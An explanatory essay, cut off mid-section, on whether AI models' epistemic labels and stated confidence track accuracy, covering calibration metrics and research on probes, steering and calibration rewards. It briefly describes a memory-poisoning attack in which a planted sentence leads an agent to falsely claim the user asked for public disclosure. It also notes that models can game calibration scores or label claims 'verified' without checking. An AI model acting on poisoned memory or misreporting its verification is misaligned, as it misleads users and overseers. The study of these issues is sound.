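# Do epistemic status labels in AI outputs track actual reliability?

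## What the labels are and how to test them

An epistemic status label is any mark on a claim that indicates how the speaker knows it or how sure the speaker is. Language models label their own statements with tags like "verified" or "assumed", percentages, words like "probably", and citations. A reader who can't check every statement can use the labels to decide which ones to check, provided that claims with stronger labels are right more often. Developers seldom publish figures on whether they are. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a figure for how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

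Suppose that someone asks an assistant with access to a building's maintenance files when the boiler warranty ends, and gets this answer:

> The boiler was installed on 14 March 2021 (verified). The warranty lasts five years from installation (assumed). It therefore ended on 14 March 2026 (inferred).

Most readers would take "verified" to mean that the model opened the installation record and found the date there, and that the date is right. They would take "inferred" to mean that the model worked out the end date from other claims by a sound step. They would read "assumed" as a warning that the model checked nothing and needed the five-year term to continue. Many would also read the three words as a scale, with "verified" at the top and "assumed" at the bottom. That scale doesn't hold for this answer, because the end date depends on both the installation date and the five-year term. Unless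 two errors cancel out, the end date cannot be more likely to be right than the term, although "inferred" sounds stronger than "assumed".

### Source and certainty

Source-type labels, such as "verified", "inferred" and "assumed", indicate how the speaker came by a claim, as citations do. Other labels indicate how likely the claim is to be true. These include stated confidence, which is a probability or level of certainty that the model writes out, and words that hedge or express certainty, such as "probably" and "I am sure". *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023), an early typology for language models, makes the same distinction by separating "I'm sure it's" from "Wikipedia says it's".

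Linguists have argued about the same distinction for much longer, because more than a quarter of the world's languages mark the source of a statement in their grammar. A speaker of Tariana, a language of northern Brazil, chooses among five markers according to whether they saw the event, heard or felt it, inferred it from visible traces, reasoned their way to it, or got it from someone else. Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, holds that such marking has no "direct connection with truth or reliability", and notes that speakers can lie by deliberately choosing the wrong marker. The linguist de Haan, in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, argues that a source marker asserts that there is evidence without interpreting it, while a word like "may" evaluates the evidence. If the light is on in John's house, a speaker can say "John is at home", "John must be at home" or "John may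 be at home", expressing different degrees of certainty based on the same evidence.

Palmer and Frajzyngier, whom de Haan disputes, hold that how a speaker knows something implies how certain it is. What the speaker saw is more believable than what they inferred, and hearsay is the least believable. De Haan's counterexamples include Kashaya Pomo, a language of northern California whose speakers present every statement that has a source marker as certain and true. If de Haan is right, the ranking is a common way to interpret the markers but isn't part of their meaning. Similarly, the idea that claims a model tags "verified" are more reliable than those it tags "inferred", and those more reliable than "assumed" ones, is a hypothesis about error rates that needs to be tested.

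English labels such as "assumed" are ambiguous unless they are defined. In Tariana, the "assumed" marker is the usual choice for common knowledge and old tradition, which speaker and listener both take as given. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that sets rules for US intelligence analysts, defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". The same label would therefore cover both common knowledge and suppositions that an analyst adopts to fill a gap.

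A label that accurately describes a claim's source may not show how reliable the claim is. If the assistant adds that 2024 was a leap year without checking a calendar, "assumed" is the accurate label, even though few statements are more certain. Suppose the assistant then takes a date from the installation record, where the engineer typed 2021 instead of 2022. "Verified" fairly describes what the assistant did, but the date is wrong.

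*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a checker for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or web search. The checker sorts each claim in an agent's response by its source: direct tool output, inference, analogy, outside testimony, absence ("no emails were found") or nothing at all. "Alice sent you 3 emails" counts as tool output, while "Alice seems worried about the deadline" counts as inference. Basu ran the checker on 1,800 constructed scenarios, two thirds of which contained a planted error. Claims rated "Fully Verified" were right 98.7 percent of the time, and most of the exceptions occurred because the tool had returned wrong data. Claims with no evidence behind them were right 71.2 percent of the time, and claims rated "Unreliable" were right 23.4 percent of the time. Planted errors may differ from the ones agents make in real use,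 so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary reliability, but the gap between the last two shows that a claim without evidence carries a very different risk from a claim with a bad rating.

It also matters who sets the label. A self-assigned label comes from the model that made the claim, while an externally assigned label comes from a program, a second system or a person that checks the claim against a record. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a format for records that accompany AI answers. The format includes externally assigned labels, which a formula sets by applying the first matching rule in a fixed list: an evidence score below 0.05 yields "speculative", a low freshness score yields "outdated", and "stable" requires four separate scores above set thresholds. The record also lists the model's declared confidence separately from the confidence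 that the evidence warrants, and notes the difference. Ozturk and Aydiner state that the label summarises a computation and does not establish that the answer is correct.

Many systems mix the two. Basu's checker has the model tag its own claims, then compares the tags with receipts of every tool call, which are signed so that the model cannot forge them. How fully a program can check a claim depends on the claim's type. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that exchange claims, has four types: measurement, citation, inference and analogy. A program can check a measurement or a citation against its source by a fixed procedure. For an inference or an analogy, the result depends on the checker, and a theorem prover gives firmer results than another language model.

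Models also assign internal probabilities to each word or answer, and these provide a measure of certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this internal certainty from the assertiveness of the wording. Most users see only the wording, so internal probabilities are not labels, though they can help explain why a label is good or bad.

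### Truth, support and process

A tester can ask three questions about the label on the boiler date: whether the boiler was installed on 14 March 2021 (truth), whether the installation record is good evidence that it was (support), and whether the model opened the record (process). A claim can pass any of these tests while failing another. A typing error in the record can make a supported claim false, and a lucky guess can be true without any support. The model may also have checked a file that describes the boiler next door, which is not evidence for the claim. Or the right file may contain the date, but the model wrote "verified" without opening it.

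He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, write the main point down as a pair of failed implications:

$$\text{Supported}(c)\not\Rightarrow\text{True}(c)\qquad \neg\,\text{Supported}(c)\not\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{True}(c)$$

"Supported" here means that the evidence for a claim satisfies a stated policy on what counts as evidence, so changing the policy can change the verdict even when the facts stay the same. He and Yu focus on agents with long-term memory. In their example, an agent reads a document in which an attacker has hidden a sentence saying that the user prefers public disclosure. When the agent later summarizes its notes, the sentence enters the user's profile, and in a later session the agent reports, "You asked me to share this information publicly." This report would pass a test of process because the agent did retrieve a stored note. He and Yu add that several notes can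 come from one document and look like independent confirmation. They count two items as independent only if their chains of origin share no starting point.

Support needs more categories than yes and no. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through an agent's work, lists five conditions that current systems often fail to distinguish: a citation is present, the source is relevant, the source supports the claim, the source contradicts it, and the answer leaves out relevant evidence. Even full support doesn't establish citation faithfulness, which means that the model drew the claim from the source it cites rather than attaching the source afterwards.

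Because a claim without support may still be true, anyone who counts errors has to decide how to treat claims that can't be verified. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia that a language model wrote entirely from memory. The audit grouped subjects by their number of steps from the starting point. From the nearest group to the farthest, the share of claims that the auditors confirmed as true fell from 94 to 56 percent, while the share they found false stayed under 2 percent. The share they could not verify either way grew as Wikipedia's coverage became sparser. On the farthest subjects, the model is right 56 percent of the time if a tester counts unverifiable claims as wrong, and more than 96 percent of the time if the tester leaves them out. An accuracy figure for a label means little unless the reader knows how the tester counted unverifiable claims.

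### The measures

Every measure below needs two inputs for each claim: its label, and a verdict on whether the claim is correct.

Label precision is the share of claims with a given label that are correct:

$$\text{precision}(L)=\frac{\text{correct claims with label }L}{\text{all claims with label }L}$$

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, apply the same quantity to hedging words and call it "marker confidence". It is the fraction of a model's answers using a given phrase, such as "fairly certain", that are right. If a model is right 60 percent of the time when it writes "fairly certain", the phrase has a marker confidence of 60 percent for that model, whatever its dictionary meaning. A reader who knew this figure could use it to interpret the phrase.

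Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of claims that prove correct. A model is well calibrated if, among all the claims it makes with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the claims:

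$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

A perfect expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The result depends on where the tester draws the confidence bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify this choice. Source-type labels such as "verified" have no numbers attached, so someone must decide what percentage each label stands for before computing its ECE.

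Discrimination is how well the labels separate correct claims from incorrect ones, whatever numbers they carry. The standard measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect claim at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With *n*₊ correct and *n*₋ incorrect claims,

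$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs won}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{pairs tied}}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}$$

Giving ties half credit is a convention, and not all papers follow it. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives them no credit. The choice makes little difference when models state many different percentages, but a large one when there are only three tags, because ties are then common.

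AUROC can also fall below chance. Ozturk and Aydiner tested whether a score based on word overlap between a claim and its source could distinguish sources that didn't address the claim from sources that contradicted it. They had set a minimum AUROC of 0.65 but got 0.008, which means the score ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. This is probably because a passage that contradicts a claim repeats most of the claim's words.

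The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to judge their own reasoning, notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Calibration is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is how widely the groups' accuracies spread around the overall average, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the share of all claims that are correct regardless of label. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

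### One hundred claims

A hypothetical model, called the sorting model here, makes 100 claims. It tags 50 as verified and gets 45 of them right, tags 30 as inferred and gets 21 right, and tags 20 as assumed and gets 12 right. Label precision is 90, 70 and 60 percent respectively, and the base rate is 78 percent.

A flat model uses each tag as often as the first model and is also right on 78 of 100 claims, but its accuracy is as close to equal across the tags as whole numbers of claims allow (39 of 50, 23 of 30 and 16 of 20). An all-verified model is also right 78 times but tags every claim "verified". All three models have the same overall accuracy, so measuring that alone cannot distinguish them.

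ECE and the Brier score require numerical probabilities, so suppose a published key defines "verified" as 95 percent, "inferred" as 75 and "assumed" as 50. The sorting model's ECE is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06. Its AUROC is based on 78 × 22 = 1,716 pairs of a correct and an incorrect claim. The correct claim has the stronger tag in 933 pairs, and both claims have the same tag in 510. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (933 + 255) / 1,716, or 0.69. Giving ties no credit would lower it to 0.54 and make the same labels look close to worthless.

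The table adds a fourth model, which uses no tags and writes "78 percent" after every claim.

| Model | Right under "verified" | Right under "inferred" | Right under "assumed" | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 45 of 50 | 21 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.160 |
| Flat | 39 of 50 | 23 of 30 | 16 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.204 |
| All-verified | 78 of 100 | none | none | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.201 |
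| "78 percent" every time | none | none | none | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.172 |

The flat model's AUROC is at chance, to within rounding, and its three tags have nearly equal precision. Changing the key can't fix this, because the tags don't separate more reliable claims from less reliable ones. The all-verified model has an AUROC of 0.50 because every pair is a tie. Its ECE shows how far it overclaims, since "verified" is supposed to mean 95 percent correct and only 78 percent of its claims are. The precision of "verified" is 78 percent for both models, so that figure alone can't distinguish a model whose three tags are uninformative from one that gives every claim the same tag.

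The fourth model has the best ECE in the table, but its labels don't help a reader decide which claims to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always stating its overall accuracy. The Brier score is harder to game, and it ranks the sorting model first. But because it is a single number, it doesn't show what kind of fault a model has. The flat and all-verified models score almost the same, 0.204 and 0.201, although their faults differ.

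AUROC doesn't measure what ECE does, which is whether the stated percentages match actual accuracy. It depends only on the order of the labels, so the sorting model would keep its 0.69 even if its key defined them as 99, 98 and 97 percent. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested several model families on question answering and arithmetic, and found that their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high calibration error. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor sorting. Rewriting the sorting model's key as 90, 70 and 60 percent reduces its ECE on these claims to zero and its Brier score to 0.156, with no change to the model.

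This sample of 100 claims is too small to establish that "inferred" is a safer tag than "assumed". With 12 right out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the precision of "assumed" runs from about 39 to 78 percent, and the interval for "inferred" runs from about 52 to 83 percent. Because small counts give imprecise estimates, Liu and colleagues exclude hedging words that occur fewer than ten times from much of their analysis.

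All the figures in the table use truth as the verdict. A tester can apply the same formulas with support or process as the verdict instead, and may get quite different numbers from the same tags. If the model opened the relevant record for all 50 claims that it tagged "verified", the tag scores 100 percent on process but 90 percent on truth.

### Three views and five questions

One view is that models can report their own reliability because what they learn includes usable information about where they are likely to be wrong. A second view is that a trustworthy label requires an outside check, because a model can produce the word "verified" as easily as any other. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) offers a proof, under stated assumptions, that a supervisor with limited means who sees only the text cannot verify whether a model is honestly reporting what it knows. A third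 view is that labels work when someone defines their terms and scores their use. ODNI attempts this by tying words such as "likely" to percentage ranges and by putting the likelihood of an event and the analyst's confidence in the judgment in separate sentences.

The views differ on five factual questions. Do the probabilities that models state match their accuracy? Do tags and hedging words keep the same meaning across subjects and models? Does a citation show that the source supports the claim? When an agent reports its work as "verified", is the work correct, given that the strength of a passed check as evidence depends on the base rate? Do readers rely on labels only as far as the labels are accurate?

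## The case that models can report their own reliability

Defenders of self-assigned labels argue that a model's computation contains evidence about whether its answer is right, and that training can teach the model to base its labels on this evidence. Labeling would then take only a few extra words and no second system. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that labels could also cover claims nobody can check yet, such as economic forecasts and open problems in mathematics. They add that a model cannot learn when to be uncertain by imitating human writing, because it makes different mistakes than people do. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they studied, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7.

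Lin et al. call a model honest if it can express in words everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. Good calibration alone doesn't establish honesty, since a model could imitate a well-calibrated person. Showing that models can report their own reliability therefore requires evidence that their stated confidence can match their accuracy, and that it draws on the model's own state rather than on how hard a question would look to anyone.

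### Early results

Lin and colleagues built a test from 21 kinds of arithmetic task and subdivided them by number of digits. They measured the percentage of questions GPT-3 answered correctly in each subdivision, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples) to write that percentage after its answer. The roughly 10,000 training examples covered only addition and subtraction.

They tested the trained model on two new kinds of question and compared it with a constant guess that gave every answer the same percentage. On questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", the model did better, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.341 for the constant guess. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant guess, scoring 0.155 against 0.153.

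Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its own accuracy, since fifty examples are too few to learn them from scratch. They also fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It predicted GPT-3's successes less well than GPT-3's stated confidence did, but the gap was small on questions with several answers. They call the evidence for self-knowledge tentative. The training targets were also averages for whole types of question, so a model trained on them learns what is hard in general.

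Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They used two measures:

- P(True): the model proposes an answer, then reads a question asking whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True".
- P(IK), for "I know": an added output layer estimates, before any answer exists, the chance that the model will answer correctly. The researchers trained this layer on the model's past successes and failures.

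Like other internal probabilities, P(True) (the probability a model assigns to its answer being correct) and P(IK) (the probability it assigns to knowing the answer) are not labels, but they show whether a model has information about its reliability that a label could convey. P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models and when the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source document or a good hint. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) could still distinguish the mathematics and coding questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its percentages were poorly calibrated on those subjects.

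Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, they compared two models of about equal ability that were trained on different data. Each model was better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is direct evidence of self-knowledge, but the effect was small.

Developers also train chat models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can worsen the calibration of a model's internal probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) confirmed this by comparing Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, before and after such training. As a remedy, the paper had models write out their confidence. In several closed models, the written numbers were better calibrated than the internal probabilities, but results for Llama-2's chat version were mixed. Two ways of wording the request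 sometimes produced drastically different calibration, which weakens the case that the numbers reflect a stable internal quantity.

### What the hidden states contain

At each layer of its network, a model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict some property, such as whether the answer will be right. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving along it raises or lowers the prediction.

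Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to compare how three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent their accuracy and their stated confidence. They had each model attempt every question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They fitted one probe to predict this success rate from the hidden state just before the answer began, using a prompt that asked only for a solution. They fitted another to predict the model's confidence rating, using a prompt that asked for the rating and told the model not to solve the problem. They then compared the two probes' directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

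In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, the first probe's output correlated with the actual success rate at 0.80, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. The two directions were nearly at right angles at every layer, with a cosine below 0.04. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so these two have no special relation. Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional spaces instead of single directions, and these were nearly as separate as random ones.

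For this comparison, Miao and Ungar calculated the confidence direction by subtracting the model's average hidden state in low-confidence cases from its average in high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Users make the same combined request when they ask an assistant to answer and say how sure it is.

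They then changed the hidden states directly, a technique called steering. To find the direction of change, they asked for confidence ratings under 11 instructions, from very cautious to very confident. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings under 25 percent from the average for ratings over 75 percent. Both averages come from the same question, so its difficulty cancels out. They then averaged these differences across questions to get the steering vector. Adding or subtracting multiples of this vector moved Mistral-7B's average confidence on the same competition mathematics questions from 65 percent down to 23 or up to 99.

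The last step joined the probe to the steering:

1. The first probe predicts the model's success rate on a question, and this becomes the target.
2. A curve measured on other questions gives the steering strength that produces the target rating on average.
3. The model rates its confidence under that strength, in a separate run from the one in which it solves the problem.

On competition mathematics, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe the gain as four- to sevenfold, but these reductions range from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold.

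The researchers conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The first probe supports the claim that the model contains usable information. But the improved ratings are accurate because of the probe, which the researchers fitted with an answer key, and the model's words only relay the probe's output. A program could print the probe's number directly, without steering the model. Because the probe sets the label, this is closer to an outside check that reads the model's internals than to a model reporting on itself.

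The probe reads the hidden state before the answer begins, so it may only be detecting hard questions, which a program could also spot from the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing probes with predictions based on features of the prompt, including the question's category. Hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall, which is within the noise, and made it 2.5 points worse on obscure subjects. The paper explains that the model itself determines whether it refuses a question, so its hidden states must contain that information, but they need not contain whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on facts outside the model.

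Two other comparisons support the view slightly more. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a predictor that already used everything observable in the output. AUROC rose in all four tests, by 0.0016 to 0.0596, with the smallest gains where the predictor was already close to perfect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in a model's reasoning added little across questions once the predictor included difficulty, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty can't explain the same-question result, so it is better evidence for self-knowledge than a high correlation across questions.

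The internal signal also seems to differ between kinds of task. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that models encode information about whether their answers are true, but that a detector fitted to one skill doesn't carry over to different ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, offer a geometric explanation. In two of three small models, the directions for correctness on science questions, school biology and a test of common misconceptions were nearly at right angles to one another. A direction fitted to the science questions helped on similar exam subjects but failed on the misconceptions test. The paper's newer title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests a more sceptical reading of such signals. If correctness has no common direction, a label that works in one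 subject may need new training for another.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also learn to state better numbers without anyone reading its hidden states. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement: they attempt a problem, and a program pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence has no effect on this payment, and a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for badly judged confidence. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

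$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

Suppose that the answer has a chance *p* of being right. With probability *p* the model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and otherwise it earns −*q*². The expected reward is therefore

$$E[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest expected reward, *p*², by reporting its true chance of being correct. If *p* is 0.7, reporting 70 percent gives an expected reward of 0.49. Reporting 95 percent gives 0.49 − 0.0625, or about 0.43, and reporting 50 percent gives 0.45.

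The formula also gives the model an incentive to answer correctly, because the expected reward, *p*², grows with *p*. The penalty alone would not. A model that accurately reported a 70 percent chance of being right would score −0.21 on average, while one that gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier training methods have this flaw. Replacing the squared penalty with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, brings the problem back because that score has no lower bound. An answer with an accurately reported 50 percent chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still scores 0.

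This derivation doesn't prove that a model has any self-knowledge. The chance *p* depends on what information the model can use. A model that can't tell its strong answers from its weak ones will maximize the reward by stating its average accuracy every time, like the model that wrote "78 percent" after every claim. Only a rise in discrimination shows that training has drawn on information beyond that average.

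Damani and colleagues did find such a rise when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from many questions. The new reward reduced ECE to 0.03, from 0.37 with the usual right-or-wrong reward, and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy hardly changed, at 62.1 percent with the new reward and 63.0 percent with the old one. The model also learned to write a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence score, but most of the gain came from the reward, since a model trained with the old reward that wrote the same kind of analysis still had an ECE of 0.34.

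However, on the training subject, a second model that the researchers trained to judge the first one's answers did almost as well as self-report, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On unfamiliar subjects, the self-reporting model was clearly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it can draw on the same internal representations it used to produce the answer.

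Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the same principle without reinforcement. When a model is about to write a percentage, it assigns a probability *w* to every number from 0 to 100. Their training method penalizes the squared error of each number, weighted by that probability:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The researchers prove that the penalty is lowest, on average, when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest its true chance of being right. The method needs one attempt per question and only 2,000 training questions. Training the model to express uncertainty in numbers also improved how it hedged in words. When the researchers asked a trained Llama-3.1-8B to express its uncertainty in prose and had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, convert the wording to percentages, AUROC averaged 0.68, against 0.62 for the same model without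 the training.

Li and colleagues also trained the small Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers, and were slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. If a much smaller model can rate GPT-4o's answers better than GPT-4o does, GPT-4o either has little private information about its own errors or doesn't use it when stating confidence. Miao and Ungar would expect the second explanation.

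### Why low confidence is hard to teach

Reinforcement can only reward or punish what a model actually writes, and most models almost never write a low number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5 percent came with a confidence below one half. Wrong answers, too, mostly carried high numbers. They show that the push training gives to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it:

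$$\text{push on value } i=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Here π is the probability that the model writes value *i*, *u* is that value's expected reward and *J* is the average reward over all values. If "20 percent" has the highest expected reward but the model writes it only once in a thousand answers, training barely makes it more likely.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted its confidence between a few high values to match its average accuracy. From an easier math test to a harder one, its accuracy dropped by 39.1 percent, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 percent.

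To fix this, they add ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100 percent if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60 percent of the time, its right answers get a target of 80 percent and its wrong ones 30 percent, which still average 60 percent across all 50 answers. They then train on equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that low values are no longer rare. After this step, all five reinforcement learning methods they tried had lower calibration error and higher AUROC, in mathematics and in other subjects.

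Cacioli (2026) ran into the same shortage in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, and his study is more instructive because he registered his method and success criteria in advance. He tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Before he trained it, the model gave nearly maximal confidence to 97.7 percent of its answers on trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on its hidden states reached 0.805 on the same questions, so the hidden states seemed to contain plenty of information that the model could have used in stating its confidence.

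Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and converted the number of right answers to a confidence target, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to state these targets. To avoid teaching it false answers, he kept only the questions where the model's most common answer was right. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent, and the project had to stop under its registered rules. The filter had removed 893 questions, mostly those with a target of 5 percent, so nearly every remaining example taught the model to write "95 percent".

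After seeing this failure, he tried again without the filter, a change he labels as exploratory, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the resulting model used almost only two numbers. Its "95 percent" answers were right 77.1 percent of the time and its "5 percent" answers 22.3 percent of the time. The two numbers are useful as tags because their label precision differs widely, but they are badly wrong as probabilities.

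Accuracy on trivia was still 7.5 percentage points below the original, so the training had changed the answers as well as the labels. Cacioli notes that the new answers may simply have been easier to sort. The experiment covers one model and one training run, so the positive half of the result is weak evidence until someone repeats it with a preregistered plan.

### Whether the gains survive a change of subject

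A self-assigned label is most useful on questions unlike those in training, where no one has measured the model's accuracy. The table compares results on the training subject with results on other subjects. "Before" refers to the unmodified model in the study by Li and colleagues and, in the other two studies, to a model trained only to answer correctly.

| Training and model | ECE on training subject, before and after | ECE on new subjects, before and after | AUROC on new subjects, before and after |
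|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.23, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.66 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63, 0.42 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.60, 0.68 |
| Li and colleagues, Ministral-8B | 0.68, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.21 | 0.52, 0.65 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with both stages | 0.32, 0.09 | 0.52, 0.18 | 0.64, 0.71 |

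Every row improves on new subjects, which counts in favour of the view because it means the models didn't merely memorize which trivia or arithmetic they were bad at. But an ECE of about 0.2 still means a typical gap of 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and an AUROC of 0.68 means that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one only about two times in three. Some results are also much worse than the averages. On questions that require unstated reasoning steps, Ministral's AUROC only went from 0.513 to 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

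A model can also get a lower ECE on a new subject by lowering its confidence in general. When Wang and colleagues used their fine-tuning stage alone, ECE outside mathematics fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's percentages came closer to its accuracy but became less useful for deciding which answers to check.

The trained models can still contradict themselves. Damani and colleagues asked their model the same questions repeatedly and added up its confidence in the different answers it gave. Since only one answer to each question can be right, the total should not exceed 100 percent. The total stayed close to 100 percent on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar subjects, because the model was highly confident in several incompatible answers.

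## The case that labels must be assigned by an outside check

Critics of self-assigned labels point out that the same model produces both the claim and its label. If the model has a boiler's installation date wrong, it relies on the same wrong information when it chooses whether to label the date "verified". Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, observe that a model will state its confidence when asked, but that "the answer is more text". In their view, training teaches a model how people express confidence, which is different from how often those people are right. All three have ties to the company Duo Dimensio and argue for another kind of model in quantitative work, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

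A shared source doesn't by itself make a label worthless. The value of a label *L* as evidence depends on how often the model writes it after correct claims and how often after incorrect ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid L)}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid L)}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}\times\frac{P(L\mid\text{correct})}{P(L\mid\text{incorrect})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In the example of 100 claims, the sorting model wrote "verified" after 45 of its 78 correct claims and 5 of its 22 incorrect ones, a ratio of about 2.5, so the label raises the odds that a claim is correct from 3.5 to 1 to 9 to 1. The all-verified model has a ratio of 1, so its label does not change the odds. Models trained to state their confidence did better than chance on new subjects, so their labels provide some evidence. The critics therefore also need to show either that ordinary training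 pushes the ratio toward 1 or that readers have no way to find out what it is.

### How training can empty a label

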